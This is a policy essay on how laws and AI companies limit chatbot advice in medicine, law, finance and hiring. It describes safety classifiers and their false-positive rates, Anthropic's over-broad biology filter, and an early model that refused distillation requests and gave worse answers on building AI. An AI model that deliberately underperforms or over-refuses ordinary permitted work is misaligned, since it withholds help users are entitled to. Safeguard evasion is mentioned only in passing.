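Human review makes the use of AI lawful only for treatment plans and recommendations. A psychologist may approve a treatment plan that AI drafted, but may not use AI to detect that a client is anxious, even if the psychologist checks the result. The EU takes nearly the opposite position. It bans the use of AI to infer emotions at work and in education, but makes an exception for medical reasons.

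The ban on therapeutic communication covers advice and also reassurance or empathy offered to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. A clinic's chatbot may remind a client about an appointment, but if the client replies that there is no point in coming because nothing helps, even a kind answer from the chatbot could break the law. The clinic would need to pass the message to a person, which is probably the right response, but the client may have to wait for a reply.

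Professionals in Illinois may still use AI for scheduling, billing and messages about practical matters. They may also use it to prepare therapy notes, analyse anonymised data and find outside services for a client. Before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, they must get the client's written consent to that specific use. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

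Nevada focuses more on how companies describe and design their products. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from stating or implying that their AI can provide professional mental health care, calling it a therapist, or offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Nevada's limits on professionals are stricter than those in Illinois. Professionals may use AI for administrative tasks such as booking, billing and organising session notes, but not in providing care directly to a patient, and they must check the accuracy of the notes it produces. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors.

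The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) lets companies offer mental health chatbots that talk much as a therapist would, which the other two states forbid. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after a gap of more than seven days and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' conversations or use them to target advertising for other products. The Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* gives companies a defence against some legal claims if they follow and document a suitable safety policy. Utah therefore mostly sets procedures for companies to follow, rather than limiting what the AI may say as Illinois does.

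None of the three laws sets stricter limits for more dangerous conversations. Illinois bars AI from treating both a mild fear of flying and a severe eating disorder. The degree of harm affects the size of the fine but not what the chatbot may say. Lawmakers may have had good reason, because a conversation about exam stress can turn into one about suicide within a few messages, and a chatbot may not notice the change.

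### The therapy laws of 2026

Five more states had enacted restrictions by mid-2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), which draws on a count by the Transparency Coalition. Colorado's ban on AI therapy chatbots took effect on August 12. Holland & Knight (2026) report that Maine's law of April 8 lets professionals use AI for administration and limited supplementary tasks, but not for treatment decisions or therapeutic communication. Professionals also need a patient's consent before using AI to record a session.

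Vermont's law of June 2026 bans AI mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of a research project approved by a review board, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). The research exception fixes a weakness in a flat ban, which can prevent researchers from finding out whether the banned service works.

Other states only stop chatbots from posing as professionals. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes laws in Tennessee and Idaho against AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Nebraska's law of April 14 forbids conversational AI services to claim that they are designed to provide professional mental health care. Under a rule like this, a chatbot can discuss someone's depression at length and give advice about it, as long as it never claims to be a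 therapist.

It is unclear how much the states have enforced any of these laws. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate any suspected violation, according to IDFPR (2025), and impose a fine after a hearing. Violations will be difficult to find, though, because conversations with an AI therapist, unlike advertisements for one, are private, and users who find the conversations comforting are unlikely to complain.

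### New York's retreat from advice to impersonation

New York considered a much broader limit, covering professions from medicine and law to engineering. The law firm Dechert (2026) notes that this range set the proposal apart from the therapy laws in other states. An early text, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have barred a chatbot's owner from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. It would also have barred any medical or psychological advice.

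According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the Senate's later version let people sue for the harm they suffered, and companies could not escape liability by warning users that the chatbot was not human. The bill exempted developers that only license their technology to others. A hospital that built a chatbot on another company's model would therefore have been liable for the chatbot's advice.

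A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). The Business Council of New York State (2026) objected that the text went much further than its sponsors' aim of stopping chatbots from impersonating professionals. The wording could also have covered general tools that answer health or legal questions, and could even have stopped a doctor from drafting clinical notes with AI. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), argued that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unauthorised practice began.

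Legislators then narrowed the bill in stages. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 6545-B* (2025) replaced the ban on advice with a ban on impersonating a licensed professional. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), amended on May 26, 2026, limited liability to operators that "knowingly" permit the impersonation. It also protected operators whose users deliberately get around their safeguards. The attorney general, rather than injured users, would bring cases, and penalties could reach $15,000 a day.

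The amendment removed most of the bill's limit on advice. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord can evict them for keeping a dog. A detailed answer based on the tenant's lease might have been illegal under the earlier wording, but the amended bill would allow it as long as the chatbot did not pose as a lawyer.

Even the narrow version stalled. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and lists no floor vote. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10675* (2026), which the same sponsor introduced on August 5, is nearly identical but adds teachers to the list of professions. It also went to the Rules Committee. Both bills will lapse with the two-year legislative session at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes them first.

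New York legislators passed a bill in June to keep minors away from chatbot features that simulate emotional relationships or promote self-harm, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the state enacted such restrictions in October. Limits that protect children from specific chatbot behaviours seem easier to pass than limits on the advice adults may receive.

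### General and personal financial advice in Australia

Australian law distinguishes personal from general financial advice by whether the advice takes the client's circumstances into account. Under the Corporations Act 2001, financial product advice is a recommendation or opinion that is meant, or could reasonably seem to be meant, to influence a decision about financial products. The advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other advice is general. Plain facts, such as a fund's fees, are not advice.

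General and personal advice both normally require a licence. A provider of general advice must warn clients that it has not considered their circumstances. A provider of personal advice has much heavier duties, including acting in the client's best interests and giving only appropriate advice.

A 58-year-old might ask a retirement fund's chatbot whether to move their savings into cash after share prices fall. The chatbot might reply, "Switching to cash after a fall can lock in losses, and we think most members do better by waiting." With the required warning, this would usually be general advice. If it instead replied, "You don't plan to retire until 67, so your savings have time to recover and you should stay in shares," that would be personal advice because it relies on the member's plans.

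The warning alone does not make the first answer general advice. If the chatbot had just asked for the member's age and retirement date, a reasonable person might expect it to have used them. The High Court of Australia decided a similar question in 2021. Westpac staff had phoned customers to encourage them to move their retirement savings into Westpac accounts. The staff said their advice was general, but the court held that it was personal.

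The line between general and personal advice is especially hard to apply to language models, because people tell chatbots about their lives without being asked and the model uses those details in its answer. A fund licensed only for general advice would have to stop its chatbot from using the information that would make the answer useful. The licence does limit what the chatbot may say, but the limit is the same whether the personal advice concerns a few hundred dollars or someone's life savings.

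### Why existing categories are attractive

Professional rules have a large advantage over new AI laws because regulators and courts have already tested them on difficult cases. Australia's highest court settled whether a disclaimer turns personal financial advice into general advice when Westpac made that argument and lost. The FDA's paired examples are also concrete, and a company can often use them to tell which side of the rule its product falls on before writing any code.

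The rules also make a person accountable who, unlike a chatbot, can lose a licence. If a doctor prescribes the wrong antibiotic after reading a software recommendation, the patient can complain about the doctor, who may lose the right to practise. Illinois likewise holds therapists fully responsible for everything the AI produces in their work.

They can also fill gaps in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as its omission of software that advises patients about antidepressants. For such specialised products, the existing categories are probably better than anything a general AI law could provide.

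### Assistants that claim no profession

The case for applying these rules to general-purpose assistants is much weaker. Medical device law depends on the purpose the manufacturer states or implies, so a company that tells users not to rely on its assistant for diagnosis can often stay outside the law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care probably does not cover such assistants either. Illinois exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a company could argue that its chatbot qualifies. Australian financial law covers those who carry on a financial services business, and it is far from clear that the maker of a general-purpose assistant does.

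A company that hires psychologists, builds a therapy chatbot and describes it honestly may have to leave Illinois. Because of these gaps in the rules, its users can then take the same problems to a general assistant that wasn't designed for therapy. The main limits on that assistant's advice may be the ones its developer chose.

Rules differ on how much weight they give disclaimers. In device law, a statement of intended purpose can help keep a product unregulated, although regulators also look at how the company markets it. Utah relies heavily on telling users that they are talking to AI. Under the New York bills and the Westpac decision, a notice alone is not enough. This stricter approach is better when the answer applies to one person's case, because that person is likely to remember the specific recommendation and forget the notice.

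Professional rules can also protect the people who already do the work. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state regulator IDFPR, presents the law as a way to protect the jobs of mental health providers, and the state's social workers' association welcomed it. In California, the sponsors of a similar bill include associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Professionals know the dangers of bad therapy better than most, so their support doesn't discredit these measures. But they suffer little when someone who can't afford a therapist loses a cheap alternative.

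Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Trials would have to establish whether AI therapy is safe and effective, and the answer probably varies a great deal between products. Illinois and Nevada make no exception for a chatbot that does well in trials, whereas regulators can approve a medical device on good evidence. A similar route to approval for chatbots would answer much of the foundation's objection.

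In the United States, limits on advice may also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. The Supreme Court refused in 2018 to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. In Chiles v. Salazar (2026), it sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as a restriction on speech. Bans on AI therapy differ from that law because they do not favour one viewpoint over another. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat it that way in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the companion service Character.AI.

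Bans on impersonation are much easier to defend than New York's original wording. They stop chatbots from deceiving users by claiming to be lawyers, while the original wording could have stopped a chatbot from giving the tenant with the dog a correct answer.

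## AI companies limit outputs by request, user and model

The company that runs an AI model can limit an answer as the model produces it, whereas a law or a review committee can only require someone else to do so. Companies can also adjust the limit to the request, the user and the capability of the model. Their limits apply to general-purpose assistants, which professional rules mostly do not cover.

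Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on an AI company's language model. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. The chatbot could explain that risk in general terms, tell the customer what to take instead, or pass the question to a pharmacist.

### Five layers of control

| Layer | How it works | Possible effect on the pharmacy's chatbot |
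|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Contract terms state what customers may do with the model | A pharmacist has to review personal advice |
| Trained behaviour | Training makes the model likely to refuse or qualify some answers | The model usually mentions the bleeding risk |
| System instructions | The developer's text precedes every conversation | The chatbot refers questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist |
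| Classifiers | Smaller AI systems check requests and answers | A filter stops an answer that recommends a dose |
| Access control | The company decides who may use which model, and with which safeguards | Pharmacists get fuller answers than customers |

A usage policy does not change the software, so it works only if customers obey it or the company catches those who don't. Training changes the model itself, but the model sometimes departs from its trained behaviour. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, considers such training necessary but not sufficient for regulated settings, because well-trained models can still give forbidden answers. The pharmacy can write system instructions itself in a few minutes, but the model may not follow them every time.

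Classifiers run separately from the main model and can catch answers it should not have given. GOV.UK Chat uses a second language model in this way to check its drafts for advice. Companies also control access by closing accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its bans can follow breaches of several policies, including one on where people may use Claude, so readers can infer little from the total about unreviewed medical advice.

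Companies combine these layers because each one misses some dangerous requests. If training and a classifier each missed 5% of them, and their misses were independent, one dangerous request in 400 would get past both. The real share is probably higher, since a request that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other.

### What two usage policies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both restrict medical, legal and financial advice but define it differently. Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's took effect eight days later.

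| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Diagnoses, changes to treatment or medication, and readings of a person's symptoms or test results | Tailored advice that requires a licence |
| Legal advice | Advice on a person's rights or a specific matter, and documents for them to sign or file | The same test |
| Financial advice | Personal recommendations on specific investments, and advice on a person's own taxes | The same test |
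| Human involvement | A qualified person reviews the advice before delivery | A licensed professional has "appropriate involvement" |
| Disclosure | The recipient must know that AI produced the advice | No general duty, but nobody may imply that the AI holds professional credentials |

Under Anthropic's policy, "A qualified person must meaningfully review a High-risk AI Recommendation". The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and hold a licence if the law requires one, and remains responsible for what the customer receives. If the pharmacy used Claude, its chatbot could not recommend a different painkiller until a pharmacist had checked the answer. It could still give general information without this review, because the policy exempts explanations that do not apply to an individual's circumstances.

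Australian financial law draws nearly the same line, and the same difficulty arises here. A reply that warfarin and ibuprofen can cause bleeding is general information in form, but the customer has already mentioned warfarin and will reasonably take the reply as a "no".

OpenAI's rule applies to "tailored advice that requires a license", so what it covers depends on local law. In many countries a shop assistant may recommend an ordinary painkiller, and it is unclear whether the rule would require a pharmacist's involvement when the chatbot does the same there. OpenAI's rule is shorter and adapts to each country, but developers can tell more easily from Anthropic's what to build.

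Both policies restrict decisions as well as advice. OpenAI does not let customers automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, insurance and essential government services. In areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommendation before anyone acts on it. It waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit.

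These rules are stricter than the EU AI Act in one respect, since neither company's standard terms would let a benefits agency's chatbot refuse claims by itself. However, Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with government customers, and OpenAI may exempt approved partners.

Anthropic's policy lets its models give general information freely, requires human review for recommendations in areas such as medicine and housing, and forbids using the models to "make or suggest decisions" in criminal justice, including on arrests, sentences and parole. Governments have rarely written output limits that are graded in this way.

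Anthropic treats physical actions separately. If someone connected Claude to an insulin pump, a qualified person would have to be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time. The pump or a separate controller would also have to enforce dose limits independently of the model's output, and the model could not set those limits. Nobody would have to approve each dose, because that would defeat the purpose of an automatic pump.

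### The person who asks at home

These rules apply mainly to businesses and developers who offer advice to others. A customer at home who asks ChatGPT or Claude the warfarin question directly probably violates neither policy, and may get a personal answer that no pharmacist has reviewed.

An earlier version of OpenAI's policy, from October 2025, forbade the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without making clear who was providing the advice to whom. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users wrongly thought the chatbot would stop answering such questions. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and interpreted the change as an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI's current wording refers to tools that give such advice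 to "others", which clears up most of the confusion.

A stricter rule for the pharmacy makes some sense. Customers trust a pharmacy's chatbot partly because it belongs to a pharmacy, and the chain has pharmacists who can check the answers. A person who asks a general assistant at home may have nobody else to ask, so requiring professional review would often leave them without an answer. But the bleeding is just as dangerous for that person, who has less protection.

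Even the pharmacy's duties are hard to enforce from outside. Anthropic can monitor what the chatbot receives and produces, but it usually can't tell whether a pharmacist read an answer carefully, just clicked "approve" or never looked at it.

### How a risk level becomes a rule

A company that wants its software to enforce a limit has to specify when the software should answer. A simple model shows how this could depend on the stakes. Suppose a correct answer brings a benefit B, a wrong answer does harm H, and giving no answer has no effect either way. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected value of answering is pB − (1 − p)H. This is positive only if

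p > H / (B + H).

If the benefit of a correct answer (B) and the harm of a wrong one (H) are both 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If H is 19, the threshold rises to 95%. A pharmacy chatbot that was 90% sure could then tell customers how long an opened bottle of cough syrup keeps, but not whether to combine ibuprofen with warfarin. Below the threshold, it could give general information or refer the customer to a pharmacist. The formula is an illustration and does not describe how any company's product works.

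The fallback also affects the threshold. If its value is V, the system should give the personal answer only when p exceeds (H + V) / (B + H). Suppose H is 19 and a pharmacist is at the counter, so a referral is worth half as much as a correct answer. V is then 0.5, and the threshold rises from 95% to 97.5%. But if the customer is alone at midnight and will probably guess, withholding the answer may also do harm. If V is −9, the threshold falls to 50%. A company that sets strict limits without considering what people do next could leave them worse off, though it would take data to show how often this happens.

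The formula also requires numbers that are hard to get. Language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers, so the system's estimate of p may be too high for the answers that matter most. The company also has to judge how much worse internal bleeding is than a sore back, even if it never writes down a number.

Correct answers to some requests are more dangerous than incorrect ones, as with instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. The same formula applies if p is the probability that the person asking will use the answer well. If misuse would do 999,999 times as much harm as honest use does good, the system should answer only if fewer than one in a million of the people asking would misuse the answer. No classifier could establish that from the text of a question, which helps explain why companies block some topics altogether and check the identity of people who need access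 to them.

### The errors a classifier makes

Even an accurate classifier limits many harmless answers, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests and 1% of them are high-stakes. A classifier that detects 95% of the high-stakes requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 9,500 high-stakes requests and 19,800 others.

| Type of request | Classifier limits the answer | Classifier lets it through | Total |
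|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Other | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

About two thirds of the answers that the classifier limits are harmless. A more sensitive setting might detect 99% of the high-stakes requests but wrongly flag 5% of the others. It would catch 400 more high-stakes requests and limit 29,700 more harmless ones, or about 74 harmless requests for each additional high-stakes one. That would not be worthwhile for questions about cough syrup, but it would be if a single miss could help someone cause an epidemic.

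Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some biology tasks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. When a classifier detects a biology question, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology, so users still get an answer. Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

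*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a report for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), describes the excessive blocking as a running joke. Some users reported that their sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which content the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that the new version had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic considers dangerous, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary by the company's current standard. The model still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet rely on it for research.

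The update was meant to let Fable 5 help people interpret lab results and understand symptoms. The usage policy counts such help as a high-risk recommendation when a business uses Claude to diagnose its patients. At least in medicine, Anthropic uses its most elaborate technical limits to guard against misuse of dangerous knowledge, and relies mainly on a contract to guard against bad advice from other companies' products.

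### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A vaccine researcher with access to Mythos might therefore get an answer about a virus that a Fable user would not get.

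The two products have the same underlying capabilities but different safeguards, so Anthropic's limits depend on both the model and the user. Verified researchers get more leeway because they are less likely to misuse a correct answer. Medical device law also gives doctors more leeway than patients, but it does so because doctors can spot a mistake.

A large laboratory can show that its research is legitimate more easily than an independent researcher can, and verifying an organisation doesn't guarantee that all its employees are careful. Anthropic partly avoids having to choose whom to approve by putting the capability into a narrower product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that Mythos also powers Claude Security, which all of the company's enterprise customers can use without direct access to Mythos.

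The limits also depend on what a model can do. Because Fable 5.1 had stronger hacking skills than earlier models, Anthropic gave its classifiers a wider safety margin, which meant they would block some harmless requests. The safeguards on the less capable Opus 5 trigger less often. This is sensible because a weaker model adds less to what an attacker could already do, but it can confuse users, since the same question may get a full answer from the cheaper model and a fallback from the more expensive one.

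Some limits in this scheme serve more than public safety. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the first version of Fable also refused requests related to distillation (training another model on its answers) and gave worse answers to questions about building advanced AI. Limits on distillation can stop someone from copying a model's capabilities without its safeguards, as OpenAI argues in its usage policies. They also protect a model's developer from competitors.

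### Taking material out of training

Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can no longer enforce most of their other limits on it. Other people can run the model on their own computers, where the company's classifiers and account bans do not apply. The most durable limit is then on what the model learned.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On a test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version Moonshot trained without these cuts.

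The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it below a rival open model from DeepSeek, which solved 85.7%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. A model with strong software skills can presumably work out a good deal about attacking software without specific training.

Removing training material limits every user equally. A hospital that wants to test its own network loses the same help from the model as a criminal who wants to break into it, and no verification programme can restore that help. Moonshot also can't tighten the limit later on copies that people have already downloaded. Removal is therefore better suited to a small body of knowledge that few honest users need than to medical advice, where the same facts about warfarin can help or harm depending on how someone uses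 them.

### Testing whether a product stays within its role

Developers who build on these models need to know whether their own limits work. Zhou proposes a set of tests for AI features in regulated software, such as an assistant that helps hospital staff use a clinical research program. One of the tests' six risk categories covers harmful advice and advice outside the product's declared purpose. If a nurse asks the assistant which treatment a patient should get, an answer could break professional or regulatory rules even if it is medically correct.

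The developer first writes questions the product should not answer, such as requests for a diagnosis. For each question, the developer defines an acceptable response, which may be a refusal, a referral or a permitted alternative. Software then checks the product's answers, and the developer repeats the tests whenever the product's model, instructions or source documents change. Australian state agencies could add such tests to their own assessments.

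Automated checks often look for refusal phrases, disclaimers and forbidden words. An answer such as "I'm not a doctor, but two tablets should be fine" might pass a crude check of this kind. Zhou rates the potential for automation as high for simple patterns but only medium for subtler content, so people still need to read some of the answers.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. The framework starts from what an AI agent can do by itself, such as converse with people, make payments or send official messages, and links each capability to possible risks and controls. For example, an agent that converses with people could endanger a user by giving unqualified medical advice. The framework rates the same kind of failure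 differently depending on the setting, so an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but is unacceptable in a legal context.

An organisation using the framework scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and adds controls for the risks that reach its thresholds on both. This saves work. In one worked example, only 10 of an imaginary research assistant's 38 possible risks need controls. But the method can miss rare disasters. The company in that example sets its thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If the pharmacy used the same thresholds and scored wrong advice about warfarin at 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, it would not have to add controls for that risk, although one mistake could kill a customer. Under the formula for answering, greater harm always makes the limit stricter, which seems better for advice.

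### Limits that act when the answer appears

The main advantage of company limits is that a classifier can stop an answer before anyone reads it, while courts and regulators mostly step in afterwards. Companies can also handle each request differently. For example, a general assistant could answer one question about cough syrup and refer the next to a pharmacist.

Companies can also correct their mistakes quickly. Anthropic retrained its overly broad biology filter within weeks. A legislature could hardly have chosen the right boundary between everyday biology and dangerous virology in advance, let alone adjusted it for each new model.

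Companies also have their own reasons to set sensible limits. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and one that refuses ordinary questions loses customers. These incentives help, but they are incomplete because users often do not discover that a plausible answer was wrong.

### Private rules that outsiders can't easily check

Companies can change their limits quickly, which helps them correct bad limits but also lets them remove good ones. OpenAI lists 14 changes to its usage policies since February 2021. In its early years it reviewed developers' applications, but in October 2022 it let developers proceed without waiting for approval, and in November it stopped requiring registration.

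Anthropic has also narrowed and then widened its rules on high-risk advice. *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced requirements for products that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance. *Usage policy update* later limited them to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, so it again covers a company that screens job applicants. This version is probably the best of the three, but job applicants had no say in any of them and could lose the protection in the next revision.

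The policies also protect the companies. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift liability to users. A company might write a strict rule for customers, do little to enforce it and cite it when something goes wrong.

Outsiders can read the policies but can't easily measure how well the technical limits work. Anthropic published the 85% reduction in fallbacks but not how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers missed. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's account of the model was a launch post, not a technical report. The scores in the post show that the cuts had an effect, but another company could not repeat the procedure from them.

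Some independent testing takes place. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company also disclosed that the new classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often. Independent testing is most valuable for hacking and weapons, where publishing every detail would help attackers.

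AI companies have less excuse for secrecy about advice on medicines, leases and pensions. A company could publish how often its assistant gives personal advice in each area, how often that advice is wrong and how often the assistant withholds a correct answer. Independent pharmacists could check a sample of the answers about drug combinations without learning anything that would help an attacker.

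## Who sets the risk level when one assistant serves every use

Rules that depend on how people use an AI system only work if someone knows the use. The maker of a hiring tool knows it before selling the tool, but the company behind a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT finds out only when a user types a request, and sometimes can't tell even from the request.

Suppose someone pastes a job advert and several CVs into an assistant and asks which fits best. The user could be a recruiter choosing whom to interview, or a jobseeker comparing drafts of their own CV. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, a system for ranking applicants is high-risk, but a system that helps candidates tailor a CV to a vacancy is not, because the candidate controls it and the employer has no part in it. If the user removes the names, the recruiter's request and the jobseeker's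 could look identical to the assistant.

The recruiter's own requests can also fall into different tiers. Under the draft, a tool is exempt if it only writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a human recruiter, but high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself, because those help determine who gets the job. In a chat, the recruiter can move from the exempt use to the high-risk one by adding "and suggest what else we should ask for".

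Under the EU AI Act, the provider has to classify the whole system, rather than each request, before putting it on the market, whether or not anyone ever uses it for hiring. The classification therefore depends on which uses count as intended by the provider.

### Paragraph 12 and the all-purpose assistant

Under the Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by definition falls outside a system's intended purpose, and it doesn't make the system high-risk. A company that expects thousands of recruiters to rank applicants with its assistant could therefore call this misuse and stay out of the high-risk tier.

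Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would make that much harder. It applies when a company's documents and marketing describe a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission would then treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The same ranking request could therefore count as misuse or as an intended use, depending on whether the assistant's maker clearly excludes hiring.

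A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use if the company promotes that use elsewhere. If the terms forbid hiring decisions but an advert shows a manager asking the assistant for a shortlist, the advert would defeat the exclusion under paragraph 12. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, warn that a provider whose contracts and promotional materials are inconsistent could inadvertently put its system in the high-risk tier.

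This puts strong pressure on companies to restrict uses. The argument about hiring applies equally to marking exams, scoring credit and any other listed use that an assistant can perform. A company that excluded none of these uses might have to show that one product meets the high-risk requirements for all of them. Most of the technical standards that would help it do so don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

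Companies would also lose sales by excluding these uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions. They would have to stop advertising some of those uses or accept the high-risk duties.

The legal basis for paragraph 12 is open to challenge. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". A company that calls its assistant useful for everything has not specified hiring, and a court might decide that the Commission can't fill in the missing purpose. The counterargument is that "everything" includes hiring, and that a company that attracts employers with this claim should take responsibility for it. This is persuasive for companies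 that sell to employers, but weaker for a small developer whose chatbot is open to anyone and whose website never mentions work.

### Whether the paragraph will survive

The European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on May 19, 2026, and invited comments until July 23. No final version seems to have appeared by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated November 24, lists a draft template for fundamental rights assessments but no final guidelines on classification.

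Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable. Paragraph 12 could still be changed or removed.

The final guidelines won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from the guidelines when they check how a company has classified its product.

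### Does a written restriction need software behind it?

Paragraph 12 calls for limits that a company describes "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials, but it doesn't require the software to enforce them. Read literally, it would let a company remove recruiters from its adverts and exclude hiring in its terms and manuals, while the assistant still ranked applicants as readily as before.

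The law firm Gowling WLG goes further than the draft's text, advising that a disclaimer can't keep a system out of the high-risk tier if people will realistically use it for high-risk purposes. The text says a disclaimer alone is not enough only where the company's presentation of the system provides for or promotes the excluded use.

In the draft's section on elections, the European Commission says a general-purpose system stays out of the high-risk tier if it has "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. Its examples are a chatbot that clearly says it can't give voting advice, and one that gives only neutral facts about voting procedures, parties and candidates. The recruitment section has no such passage, so the draft doesn't make clear whether an assistant must also decline to rank applicants.

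The final guidelines should probably require some technical enforcement. A restriction written only into the terms of service protects the company more than the applicants, who never see those terms. The Act's new ban on sexual deepfakes already requires makers of general image tools to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and a similar test would suit hiring. A company would pass if its assistant normally declined to rank real applicants, even if a determined recruiter could still trick it.

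### When the user becomes the provider

A user can also give a system a new purpose after its provider has classified it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party can take on a provider's duties by doing any of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
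- changing the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for general-purpose assistants. If an employment agency takes an assistant sold for writing letters and sets it up to rank applicants, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it normally has to give the agency information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This gives companies another reason to write such exclusions.

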